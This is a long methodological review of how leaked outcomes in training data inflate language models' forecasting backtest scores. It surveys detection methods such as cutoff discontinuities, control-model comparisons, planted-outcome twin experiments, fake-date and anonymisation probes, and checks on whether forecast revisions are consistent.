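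A flat profile therefore doesn't show that a model never saw the material. But having seen it may not have helped much with the rewritten problems, in which case their scores need little correction. To correct a score, an evaluator needs to know how much exposure raised it, which can't be inferred from the fact of exposure alone.

### What the scores leave undetermined

Zhang and Stadie prove that this problem has no solution within the backtest. Let m be the average squared error that the evaluator observes, m₀ the error the model would have made using only legitimate information, and L the reduction in error due to leakage. All three can vary with a question's difficulty, x, and with g, the time from the training cutoff to the resolution date, which is negative for questions resolved before the cutoff. Then

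m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

The proof assumes only that leakage doesn't increase the average error before the cutoff, and that L is zero after it. Recency is part of m₀, which can change over time in any way. The evaluator wants to know the inflation, B, which is the average of L over the questions resolved before the cutoff.

The theorem states that the forecasts, outcomes, dates and difficulty of the questions are compatible with every value of B from 0 up to the average of 1 − m before the cutoff. To see why, choose any number t between 0 and 1 and suppose that, before the cutoff,

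m₀ = m + t(1 − m) and L = t(1 − m)

Subtracting L from m₀ gives m for any t, so every choice of t predicts exactly the scores the evaluator observed. If t is 0, there was no leakage. If t is 1, the model would have been completely wrong on every question without leakage. Since t can take any value between these extremes, so can B. B can't fall outside this range because a squared error can't exceed 1.

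For an observed score of 0.15, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. An evaluator could reasonably assume that the honest forecasts would have scored no worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. This narrows the range to 0–0.10, but even 0.10 would be far larger than the differences that usually separate leading models. Adding 100,000 questions would make the 0.15 more precise but would not narrow this range.

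Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu proved in 2025 that one cannot recover a model's forecasting ability from its forecasts alone once the model has trained on the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie add recency to the problem and show that one suitable piece of outside information can solve it.

### Why a faint memory helps so much

To describe how leakage changes a single forecast, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast, H, towards the outcome, Y:

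P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here P is the forecast that the evaluator sees. Leakage moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome, an effect called convex pull, and w is called the extraction weight. If w is 0, the outcome has no influence on P, and if w is 1, P matches the outcome.

In the budget example, suppose H is 0.46 and w is 0.5. The bill passed, so Y is 1, and P is half of 0.46 plus half of 1, or 0.73. The honest forecast would have had a squared error of 0.54², or about 0.292, while the contaminated one has a squared error of 0.27², or about 0.073. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome therefore removed three-quarters of its squared error.

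The general rule follows from subtracting Y from both sides:

P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y)

Squaring this gives an error of (1 − w)²b, where b is the honest Brier score, (H − Y)². The saving is the difference between b and this error:

saving = b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

| Extraction weight (w) | Share of the honest error that disappears |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 94% |
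| 1 | 100% |

A partial memory helps so much because the Brier score squares the error. On pass-or-fail tasks, such as writing a program, the benefit is proportional to w.

The reduction in Brier score also depends on b, so leakage helps most when the outcome was surprising. If the honest forecast for the budget had been 90%, the same extraction weight would have reduced the score by only 0.0075. If it had been 10%, the reduction would have been about 0.61. The share of contaminated questions is therefore a poor guide to how much leakage distorts the backtest score. Suppose one question in five leaks, with a weight of 0.5. If the honest Brier score on those questions is 0.01, the backtest's average score improves by 0.0015. If it is 0.5, the average improves by 0.075.

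Convex pull is an assumption that a single forecast can't test, since any probability between H and Y fits some value of w. It also assumes that leaked information never misleads, but a leaked report that the finance minister had resigned might lower the forecast for a bill that then passed. The two methods for measuring score inflation don't depend on convex pull, and if some leaks mislead, they measure the net effect.

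### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

The first method, which economists call regression discontinuity, is to check whether scores suddenly worsen at the training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should go stale gradually, but its training data should contain no outcomes reported after the cutoff, so a sudden worsening there would be due to leakage.

For a model with a cutoff of 31 August, the evaluator would:

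1. Take questions that resolved within, say, 90 days on either side of 31 August.
2. Adjust for difficulty, for example by scoring each forecast against the crowd forecast made at the time.
3. Estimate the score just before and just after the cutoff, and take the difference.
4. Repeat the calculation at dates that have no significance for the model. Jumps of a similar size at those dates would suggest that something else is responsible.

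The main assumption is that the scores would have changed smoothly without leakage. A new batch of harder questions in September would break it. So would a wrong cutoff, or training data that thins out over several months instead of stopping.

Two other problems make the jump too small. Some outcomes are practically certain before they are official. If every party had announced its vote by late August, a model could forecast a September vote almost perfectly from legitimate information, and its scores wouldn't worsen at the cutoff. Text about an event also takes time to appear and enter a training set, so a model may have read much more about votes in March than about votes in the last week of August. The jump can therefore be small even when there is a lot of leakage on older questions.

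Even a well-measured jump applies only to questions near the cutoff. To correct the score for a whole backtest, the evaluator has to estimate leakage-free scores for earlier dates by extending the post-cutoff trend backwards. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with programming problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the curve and period they chose, and they reported only the jump.

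### Comparing with a model that cannot know the outcomes

The second method uses a control, an older model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. The control may show how much harder forecasting became from one period to the next. The method compares the two models' changes in score between the periods, which economists call difference-in-differences. The control can't show what the tested model would have forecast for the budget bill without leakage, because it is a different forecaster.

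Here is how it would work with invented scores:

| | Brier score before the cutoff | Brier score after the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Control | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The control's score worsened by 0.02 for reasons other than leakage. If the tested model's score would also have worsened by 0.02 without leakage, the other 0.04 is inflation. Adding that to the measured score gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19, which the evaluator should report with a margin of error. This adjustment corrects only the average and doesn't show what any single forecast of 73% would have been without leakage.

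The control can be a much worse forecaster than the tested model, because only the change in its score matters. But its score must change over time in the same way as the tested model's, on the same mix of questions. If the control forecasts so badly that fresh knowledge makes no difference, its score might stay at 0.24 in both periods, and the evaluator would count the whole 0.06 as leakage. A control whose knowledge goes stale faster than the tested model's would lead the evaluator to underestimate leakage.

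The two requirements are hard to meet together. A control that doesn't know the outcomes usually has an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge is more out of date than the tested model's. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* mentions a possible source of clean controls, a 4-billion-parameter model that Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu trained on a trillion tokens of text filtered by date. But a model that small could easily be too weak to compare with a leading one.

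An evaluator can partly test the match by checking whether the two models' scores move in parallel on questions that neither could have seen. The check doesn't work for the period before the cutoff, because leakage hides how the tested model's scores would have moved without it.

### Planting the outcomes

To test whether these methods measure leakage correctly, Zhang and Stadie created models whose leakage they knew. They took the base version of Qwen3.5-35B and trained two copies of it further, each on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions. The documents for one copy stated the outcomes, while the other copy was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed. Both copies gained the same background knowledge, so any difference between their forecasts should be due to the outcomes.

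They planted documents for 988 questions, leaving out those that the original model already answered confidently and correctly. For each question, they randomly chose whether the model would read 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies.

The twins' Brier scores hardly differed on questions with no planted documents (−0.003). One copy of the outcome improved the score of the twin that read the outcomes by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063. At 64 copies, that twin's probabilities were on average 14 percentage points closer to the outcome than the other's. Recency also had a substantial effect, as the documents without outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.036 compared with the original model, more than half the improvement from 64 copies of the outcome.

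Leakage also improved scores most on the questions where the forecast made without it was furthest off, as the formula predicts. At 64 copies, the improvement rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions were within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons. The largest miss was on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read (an extraction weight of about 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on the easier questions). An evaluator who assumed the same weight for every question would therefore overcorrect on the hardest ones.

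Zhang and Stadie then analysed the twins as an outside auditor would, by comparing scores from the three months before and after the last date for which they had planted outcomes. The jump was 0.052 for the contaminated twin and 0.012 for the clean one. At a date four months earlier, where there should have been no jump, the estimate was −0.014. The method therefore detected the leakage at the right date, but the true inflation, averaged over all the questions with assigned doses, was 0.024, less than half the jump.

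Part of the difference came from a side effect. The answer to 83% of the planted questions was "no", and the contaminated twin became more likely to answer "no" in general. Its average probability of "yes" fell by nearly 10 points even on later questions, whose outcomes had not been planted. This did little harm to its score on the earlier questions, where "no" was usually right, but it worsened the Brier score by 0.028 on the later ones, where 36% of the answers were "yes". Comparing scores across the cutoff doesn't show whether a model did too well before it or too badly after it, so an auditor who added the full 0.052 to the model's score would have made it look like a worse forecaster than it was.

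Ordinary training data would probably cause a weaker side effect, because it isn't a concentrated batch of short articles with mostly negative outcomes. The experiment also tests only one base model and only additional training, which may not reproduce what happens when a model learns from scratch. Results from Hubble suggest that the pattern also holds for training from scratch. Wei and colleagues trained this set of models with test questions and answers inserted in the data, and the benefit rose from about 1 percentage point of accuracy for one copy to about 21 points for 16 copies and 40 points for 256.

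### What the methods find in leading models

Zhang and Stadie first looked for a jump in scores at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For comparison, they used two models with a later cutoff, whose scores should not jump at those dates. The estimated jumps ranged from −0.051 to 0.034, and none was significant.

They then compared five models with GPT-5, whose training ended in September 2024, on questions from before and after July 2025. They had chosen GPT-5 as the control before looking at any results. The detection limit in the table is the smallest inflation that the test would find 80% of the time:

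| Model | Gap before adjustment | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly positive. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate for Qwen rose from 0.020 to 0.055. A control that is too weak should raise the estimate, but neither figure differs significantly from zero.

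These results are weak evidence that the models are free of leakage. In the first test, the detection limits ranged from 0.053 to 0.111. The deliberately contaminated twin's jump was 0.052, so most of the nine tests would probably have been inconclusive about a smaller effect, and all nine limits were well above the twin's true inflation of 0.024. The negative results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are statistically significant, which suggests that GPT-5's scores worsened too quickly for it to be a good match. Such a mismatch would hide leakage. Qwen's developer gives only the year 2026 as the model's cutoff, so Qwen may have been trained on outcomes from both before and after July 2025, and equal leakage on both sides of that date would cancel out.

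The method did find contamination in older models where other researchers had already documented it. On dated programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate fell 9 percentage points more than the controls' at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at the other dates tested, although the result for Claude became marginal after an adjustment for difficulty.

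GPT-5.5, a leading model, did show a jump at its cutoff on forecasting questions. ForecastBench archives forecasts that models made before the questions resolved, so the outcomes can't have leaked into them. Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5.5 the same questions after they had resolved and compared its answers with the archived forecasts of two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger on questions from the three months before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions from the three months after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

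This estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Some archived forecasts were also made closer to the resolution date than others. When Zhang and Stadie limited the comparison to forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead, a restriction they had not planned, the jump rose to 0.108. With a window of 120 days on either side of the cutoff, it was 0.061. Adjusting for the trend after the cutoff barely changed the main estimate, which became 0.074.

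The same kind of comparison produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no jump should exist, so the margin of error probably understates the uncertainty. The main estimate is still larger than any of these false jumps. In the earlier test with other control models, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034 and not significant. But those controls had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have learned many of the same outcomes, in which case subtracting their scores would remove part of the leakage.

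The evidence suggests some contamination in GPT-5.5's scores, but the amount is much less certain. The 0.078 figure may include side effects such as the twin's tendency to answer "no", and it applies only to questions near the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie call it "a contamination footprint, not an accusation" and do not use it to adjust the model's overall score.

### The simulated-ignorance gap reconsidered

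The recency objection also applies to *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the study of models told to use only knowledge from before 2023, but it affects some of the study's evidence more than the rest.

The same models did worse on the same earlier questions when they received the instruction. This result doesn't depend on a comparison across dates, and only the prompt changed, so neither recency nor difficulty can explain it. The instruction evidently suppressed something that had been helping, but the result doesn't show how much of it remained.

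The remaining gap of 0.064 to 0.097 needs a better control. It comes from comparing scores before and after the cutoffs, as the standard check does, and Zhang and Stadie found gaps of up to 0.061 where no outcome could have leaked. Subtracting the human forecasters' decline of 0.011 leaves 0.053 to 0.086. But people read the news until the day they make a forecast, so their knowledge doesn't become outdated as a model's does. This makes them a flawed control in the same way as a model that is too weak, and some of the gap left after the subtraction may be due to recency.

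Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 gives a rough difference-in-differences estimate. DeepSeek's score worsened by 0.094 from the late-2024 questions to the later ones, while GPT-5.1's worsened by only 0.006. With GPT-5.1 as the control, the estimated inflation is 0.088.

The paper argues that recency can't explain the difference because both models were equally far from the resolution dates. But they were not equally far from their own training cutoffs, so the 0.088 difference includes the benefit of DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge as well as any outcomes it remembered. The difference is still evidence that the instruction didn't fully work, because the instruction ruled out using either.

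The best evidence that the models remembered outcomes is that each model's scores worsened sharply at its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's quarterly average (higher is worse) rose by about 0.13 around September 2024, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 around January 2025. A change in question difficulty would have affected both models at the same time, and the benefit of recent knowledge should fade gradually.

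But quarterly averages are too coarse to show whether the change was sudden, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The DeepSeek figure also looks unstable. If the score rose by 0.17 from its late-2024 level of 0.136, it reached about 0.31 in early 2025, well above the model's average of 0.23 for all later questions. Monthly scores with margins of error, and the same calculation at dates unrelated to either model's training cutoff, would show whether these jumps are real. The evaluator would also need a control model trained on the same autumn news with the outcomes removed, like the clean twin in Zhang and Stadie's experiment, to separate the effect of remembered outcomes from that of more recent background knowledge.

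## Can recall be detected in an individual forecast?

An evaluator can use an estimate of total inflation to correct a model's average score, but not to decide whether to trust the 73% for the budget bill. To judge that forecast, the evaluator can ask the model more questions about the bill, or change details of the original question and see whether the forecast changes. It is much easier to show that the model knows the result of the vote than that this knowledge produced the 73%.

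### Asking for the outcome

The most direct test is to ask the model for a fact it could only have learned after the as-of date. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu did this in 2025 with economic and financial data. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial forecasts, reports that GPT-4o gave closing levels of the S&P 500 share index with an error below 1% for dates inside its training window, and did much worse on later dates. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* reports that hiding identifying details and telling the model to respect the as-of date did not prevent recall.

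An error below 1% is weaker evidence of recall than it seems, because the index often moves by less than that in a day. A model could know the index's approximate level that month without knowing whether it rose on a particular day. The evaluator should therefore ask the model for the fact that settles the forecast.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu's non-identification argument is that even a correct answer doesn't establish what caused the forecast. A model that can state the result of the vote might still have given 73% because of the committee's approval alone. Establishing the cause would require the forecast the model would have made without the later training text, which it can no longer make.

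### Lookahead Propensity

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* makes the recall question into a test for a whole set of forecasts. The researchers give Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before writing a word, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, so the researchers can read off the probabilities of the three answers. Lookahead Propensity (LAP) is the probability that the model commits to a direction:

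LAP = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up" when given only the name, ticker and date.

For the test itself, the model rated 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a company's shares. The researchers then fitted this equation, which also allows for differences between companies and between dates:

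next-day return (%) = 0.141 × rating + 0.024 × LAP + 0.162 × (rating × LAP)

The last term is the interaction between the rating and LAP. A rating one step higher predicts a return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP is 0 and 0.30 points higher when LAP is 1. The ratings were therefore about twice as informative where the model's output included a claim to remember the day.

The test treats a contaminated forecast as the forecast the model would have made from the news alone, plus a share of the surprise, the part of the outcome that the news could not have revealed. That share grows with LAP. If none of the surprise enters the forecasts, the ratings should be equally informative at every level of LAP, and the interaction should be zero. A positive interaction suggests that memory contributed to the forecasts.

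The researchers found the same pattern when the model used transcripts of companies' earnings calls to predict their capital spending two quarters later. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP strengthened the prediction by about 12% of its average effect, compared with 32% for stock returns. The result for capital spending was only just statistically significant.

After the model's cutoff in December 2023, LAP fell almost to zero and neither interaction was significant. The researchers take this as confirmation that memory was responsible. The fall in LAP is striking, although a model trained to answer "unknown" about recent dates would show it too. The interactions are less convincing. Multiplying each published coefficient by the standard deviation of LAP in the same period puts them on a common scale:

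| Forecasts | Cases | Average LAP | Extra effect per standard deviation of LAP (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, before the cutoff | 91,357 | 0.41 | 0.067 |
| Stock returns, after | 7,568 | 0.000007 | 0.058 |
| Capital spending, before | 106,994 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
| Capital spending, after | 6,744 | 0.0000002 | 0.091 |

The effects after the cutoff are about as large as those before it, but they are not significant because there are far fewer cases. The test therefore hasn't shown that the effects disappeared. Something other than memory may contribute, such as the amount of attention a company receives. Days like Kodak's are memorable because the news moved the price a lot. An honest rating would also predict a larger return on such days, contrary to what the proof behind the test assumes.

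The capital-spending results are another reason for caution. The direction the model leaned when asked to recall a company's spending still predicted that spending after the cutoff, when there should have been nothing to recall. This analysis compared companies within an industry, not each company with its own average, so the model's answers may simply have reflected which companies tend to invest heavily.

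Another version of the paper measured LAP by estimating how likely the headline itself was to be in the training data, and its results better support the memory explanation. With Llama 2, the interaction was positive before the model's release and slightly negative afterwards.

A high LAP means little for a single forecast because it measures the model's commitment to an answer, not the answer's accuracy. In the half of cases with the highest LAP, a confident "up" predicted a return only about 0.6 points higher than a confident "down" did. Half of all returns in the sample were below −1.0% or above 1.1%, so a model that remembered the direction would have separated the rising days from the falling ones by about 2 points or more. Many of its confident answers must have been guesses. A model asked about the budget vote could likewise put 95% on "passed" because most budgets pass.

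The test can also miss complete memorization. Suppose the model has memorized half of the outcomes and copies them into its forecasts, but knows nothing about the others. In both halves, a forecast that is one point higher then goes with an outcome that is one point higher on average, so the interaction can be zero.

### Changing the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from Russia's central bank, keep the evidence in the prompt fixed and change the date. Here is one of their pairs of prompts, which ask for the lower bound of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead:

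| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| "Today" | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Current interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Latest economic growth | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Latest inflation | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Use no other knowledge from after | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
| Forecast for | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |

The model's training data cannot include the interest rate in 2031. If the model follows the instruction, it has the same information in both cases and should give the same range of forecasts. If the forecasts change with the date, it has probably used training data about 2005 or 2006.

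The researchers tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the interest rate, inflation and economic growth. They collected 100 forecasts for each prompt at 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, so they could compare the two distributions at every date. All three models failed the overall test for all three variables. The test adjusts for the number of dates, but a model can still fail because of one sufficiently extreme date. Here, the forecasts differed at many dates, most visibly around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020.

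Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under a fake date in 2030. They mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession under the real date, but gave more weight to the risk of inflation under the fake one. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the real date because they identified a recovery from the pandemic.

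These failures show that the models did not follow the instruction, but not that they had information about the outcomes. An economist in November 2008 would also have known about the financial crisis. A model that did not apply the three-year gap and used everything published up to the forecast date would fail the test even if it had no information from after that date.

A second version of the test removes the gap by allowing knowledge up to the forecast date. All three models also failed this version, but a difference in it can come from either hindsight or legitimate background knowledge. The clearest evidence of hindsight came from reading the answers. In an inflation forecast dated August 2008, Qwen mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Eliseev and Seleznev found few such references in the answers they read.

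A model may also react to the date itself. To check, the researchers set "today" to a series of future dates up to 2035, about which the models could know nothing. The forecasts mostly changed little. But Qwen's growth forecasts varied with the season, and when given the figures for February 2025, its growth and inflation forecasts varied about as much between future dates as between the real and fake ones. The test can also miss recall, because a model that uses later knowledge under both dates may give matching forecasts.

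The method suits prompts that consist of a few numbers. An evaluator could change the budget bill's date to 2031, but the parties and politicians involved would still indicate the original year.

### Changing the names or the wording

Anonymisation removes such clues. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. In a second version, they replaced the company's name, its abbreviations and up to 20 of its products and services with "Blahblahblah". They then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. The table shows average daily returns in hundredths of a percentage point, ignoring trading costs:

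| Headlines | Period | With names | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Before the cutoff (September 2021) | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | Before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Collected from the web | After the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | After the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Before the cutoff, the anonymised headlines did better than the originals, although the difference was statistically significant only for Thomson Reuters. They would have done worse if memory of the outcomes had been the main influence. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the names also caused a distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company interfered with reading the headline, and that this outweighed any help from memory.

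One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan, another drug company, for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad news for Allergan when it saw Allergan's name and good news when it did not. Allergan's shares rose 6% immediately, but the deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%. The model may have remembered the collapse, in which case later knowledge made its short-term forecast worse.

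The results don't give a usable estimate of leakage. Only distraction should remain after the cutoff, so if it was equally strong in both periods, subtracting the later result from the earlier one should isolate the benefit of memory. The difference is about 3 units a day for Thomson Reuters and −11 for the other headlines. Memory of the next day's return should not reduce profits, so either the returns are too noisy or the distraction changed between the periods.

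Anonymisation can also leave clues. In one headline the researchers replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left "Halo Infinite", the name of a Microsoft game. Removing more details can also remove useful information. Roy and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues on earnings calls, where this loss of information often did more harm than the bias that anonymisation was meant to remove. If the forecast for the budget bill fell from 73% to 46% without the country's name, the missing name might have kept the model from recalling the vote, or from using legitimate knowledge of how that parliament treats committee reports.

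The evaluator can instead keep every detail and vary only the wording. Zhang and Stadie average a model's forecasts over several paraphrases of each question and look for underconfidence, a side effect of partial memory. Suppose the model would give each of many bills a 46% chance of passing if it remembered nothing, and memory moves each forecast halfway to the outcome. It then gives 73% to every bill that passed and 23% to every bill that failed. All the bills at 73% passed, so the model looks underconfident. The test measures this as a positive covariance between the forecast and its error (the outcome minus the forecast).

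A model that has completely memorized the outcomes gives 100% or 0% and is always right, so the covariance is zero and the test detects no leakage. Overconfidence can also hide the effect. In the experiment with planted outcomes, the raw covariance was negative for both the contaminated model and its clean twin. The leakage became visible only after Zhang and Stadie corrected for calibration and subtracted the clean twin's result. On leading models, the correction was too unstable to use.

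### Events nobody could have predicted

Another approach uses questions on which an honest forecaster could do no better than chance. As Eliseev and Seleznev describe it, a 2024 test by Sarkar and Vafa checks whether models can name the winners of close elections and identify companies' risk factors from earnings calls. If a model answers accurately when the information available at the time did not point to the answer, it probably learned the answer from later data.

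Recall is easier to detect across a set of events than in a single forecast. If 20 elections were even contests, a model without hindsight would pick at least 17 winners only about once in 800 attempts. But it would pick the winner of any one election half the time, and an overconfident model might give that winner a probability of 99%, so one confident, correct forecast is weak evidence of recall.

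A single correct answer can reveal a model's knowledge of the outcome if the question has many possible answers. If the model correctly gives the vote that passed the budget as 163 to 158, luck is an unlikely explanation. An evaluator could then reasonably exclude the budget bill from the backtest without proving that the 73% forecast depended on the result.

The events must have been unpredictable beforehand, and a close result doesn't guarantee that. An election decided by a few hundred votes may have had a clear favourite, and a model with good information could have predicted the winner. Surprising events also tend to attract heavy coverage, so a model may recall them better than an ordinary committee vote. A high rate of recall on such events therefore can't be applied to the rest of a backtest.

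### Looking for the text in the training data

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Methods usually rely on the model assigning higher probabilities to the words of a text it has seen. One method, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens (often the lowest 20%), on the theory that an unfamiliar text will contain some tokens to which the model assigns very low probabilities.

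On the training data of large language models, these methods do little better than guessing. A likely reason is that a model reads most texts only once or a few times among trillions of words, and many news reports resemble one another, so one report leaves little trace of its own. Roy and colleagues describe two studies that explain why earlier results looked better. Duan and colleagues traced those results to differences in date between the texts a model had seen and those it had not. Das and colleagues beat the leading methods on nine published test sets without querying any model, by exploiting differences between the seen and unseen texts.

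Roy and colleagues found a similar problem in financial forecasting. They computed five membership scores for seven open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on 42,800 prompts. For a fixed date, they checked whether the scores could distinguish models whose training period included that date from those whose training period did not. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, which would be 0.5 if the scores were no better than guessing.

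Some models produce higher scores on every text, whether or not they have seen it. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the scores performed at about chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.537. The raw AUCs had ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. Filtering out forecasts that the scores marked as contaminated didn't improve a simulated portfolio either, and dropping the weakest model worked better. The models were small by current standards, so detection might work better in larger ones, which tend to memorize more.

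Even a perfect membership test would often fail to show whether a model had learned the outcome. Zhang and Stadie point out that such tests largely miss leakage, because models also learn outcomes from other texts, like the July article about the ministry's spending. A test on the budget question could correctly show that the model had not trained on it, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the forecast was clean. A match can also mislead, since a model that trained on the news item of 10 March would have learned about the committee's approval, which was already public at the as-of date.

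### One forecast or many?

The probes need different access to the model and fail in different ways:

| Probe | What the evaluator needs | What can cause a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an exact fact | Ordinary access to the model | An informed or lucky guess | Knowledge that the question fails to draw out |
| Lookahead Propensity | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers, and many known outcomes | Memorable days on which news matters more | Complete memorization, or "unknown" from a model that knows |
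| Fake dates | Many repeated answers | Background knowledge, or a reaction to the date itself | Later knowledge used under both dates |
| Anonymisation | Ordinary access | Loss of useful background | Clues left in the text, or memory and distraction that cancel out |
| Paraphrases | Several wordings and many known outcomes | An underconfident model | Complete memorization, or leakage hidden by overconfidence |
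| Unpredictable events | A set of suitable events | Events that were easier to predict than they seemed | Recall of ordinary events |
| Membership inference | Usually token probabilities for the text | Differences in date or style, or between models | Outcomes learned from other texts |

Only some of these probes provide evidence about a single forecast. An exact answer, such as the vote count, can show that the model knows the outcome. Fake dates and anonymisation can show that a forecast depends on the date or the names, but not whether the model used the outcome or legitimate background knowledge. None of these probes measures how much of the 73% came from memory. The strongest evidence of recall in a single forecast is an explanation that cites a later event, as Qwen's did with the oil price, but most of the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read contained nothing so explicit.

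False alarms also matter more for one forecast than for a set. Suppose leakage has contaminated one forecast in five, and a probe flags 80% of the contaminated forecasts and 20% of the clean ones. Among 1,000 forecasts, it flags 160 contaminated and 160 clean ones, so if it flags the budget bill forecast, that forecast is as likely to be clean as contaminated. The same probe can still compare two backtests of 1,000 forecasts each. If it flags 320 forecasts in the first and 200 in the second, and its error rates are the same in both, the first has many more contaminated forecasts.

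## Which patterns in a series of revisions reveal contamination?

A single forecast, such as 73%, rarely shows whether memory contributed to it. But many forecasting systems now record several probabilities for the same question, and the changes between them provide more information. An honest forecaster's revisions follow certain rules of probability, and an evaluator can check whether a model's revisions follow them without knowing what an honest forecaster would have predicted. Some kinds of leakage break these rules, but so do ordinary reasoning errors.

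### What honest revisions look like

A forecaster who expects tomorrow's news to raise its probability should raise it today. A rational forecaster's next revision therefore can't be predicted from the forecaster's current beliefs, which statisticians call the martingale property.

In the budget example, the committee approves 80% of bills that go on to pass and 40% of bills that go on to fail. On 1 March, the forecast gives the bill a 30% chance of passing, so the chance of committee approval is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%. Approval would raise the forecast to 46%, and rejection would lower it to 12.5%. Either revision would be large, but the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, average exactly 30%, so the expected revision is zero.

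In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a related rule about the size of revisions from the economists Augenblick and Rabin. The rule is that, on average, a rational forecaster's movement equals its reduction in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the squared change in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

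Suppose a forecast starts at 50%, news moves it to 70% or 30% with equal chance, and then the event happens or does not:

| Step | Expected movement | Uncertainty before | Expected uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The news arrives | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| The outcome arrives | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

Expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty because of the martingale property. If the second forecast p₁ averages p₀, the expected value of (p₁ − p₀)² is the average of p₁² minus p₀², which is also the expected fall in p(1 − p). Too much movement relative to that fall suggests that a forecaster swings back and forth without becoming more certain. Too little suggests entrenchment, where the forecaster drifts further in the direction it already favoured.

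Both rules hold under the forecaster's own beliefs. When an evaluator averages over real questions, the rules hold only if the forecasts are calibrated. If a model gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, news will lower its forecasts on average, and an outsider could predict that drop.

### How language models revise

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested the first rule on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model estimated the probability that the reasoning expressed at each stage. The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing each revision on the probability before it. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall.

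When a model reasoned step by step on its own, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037 per reasoning step, so a model at 80% would revise upwards by about 2 points more than a model at 20%. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

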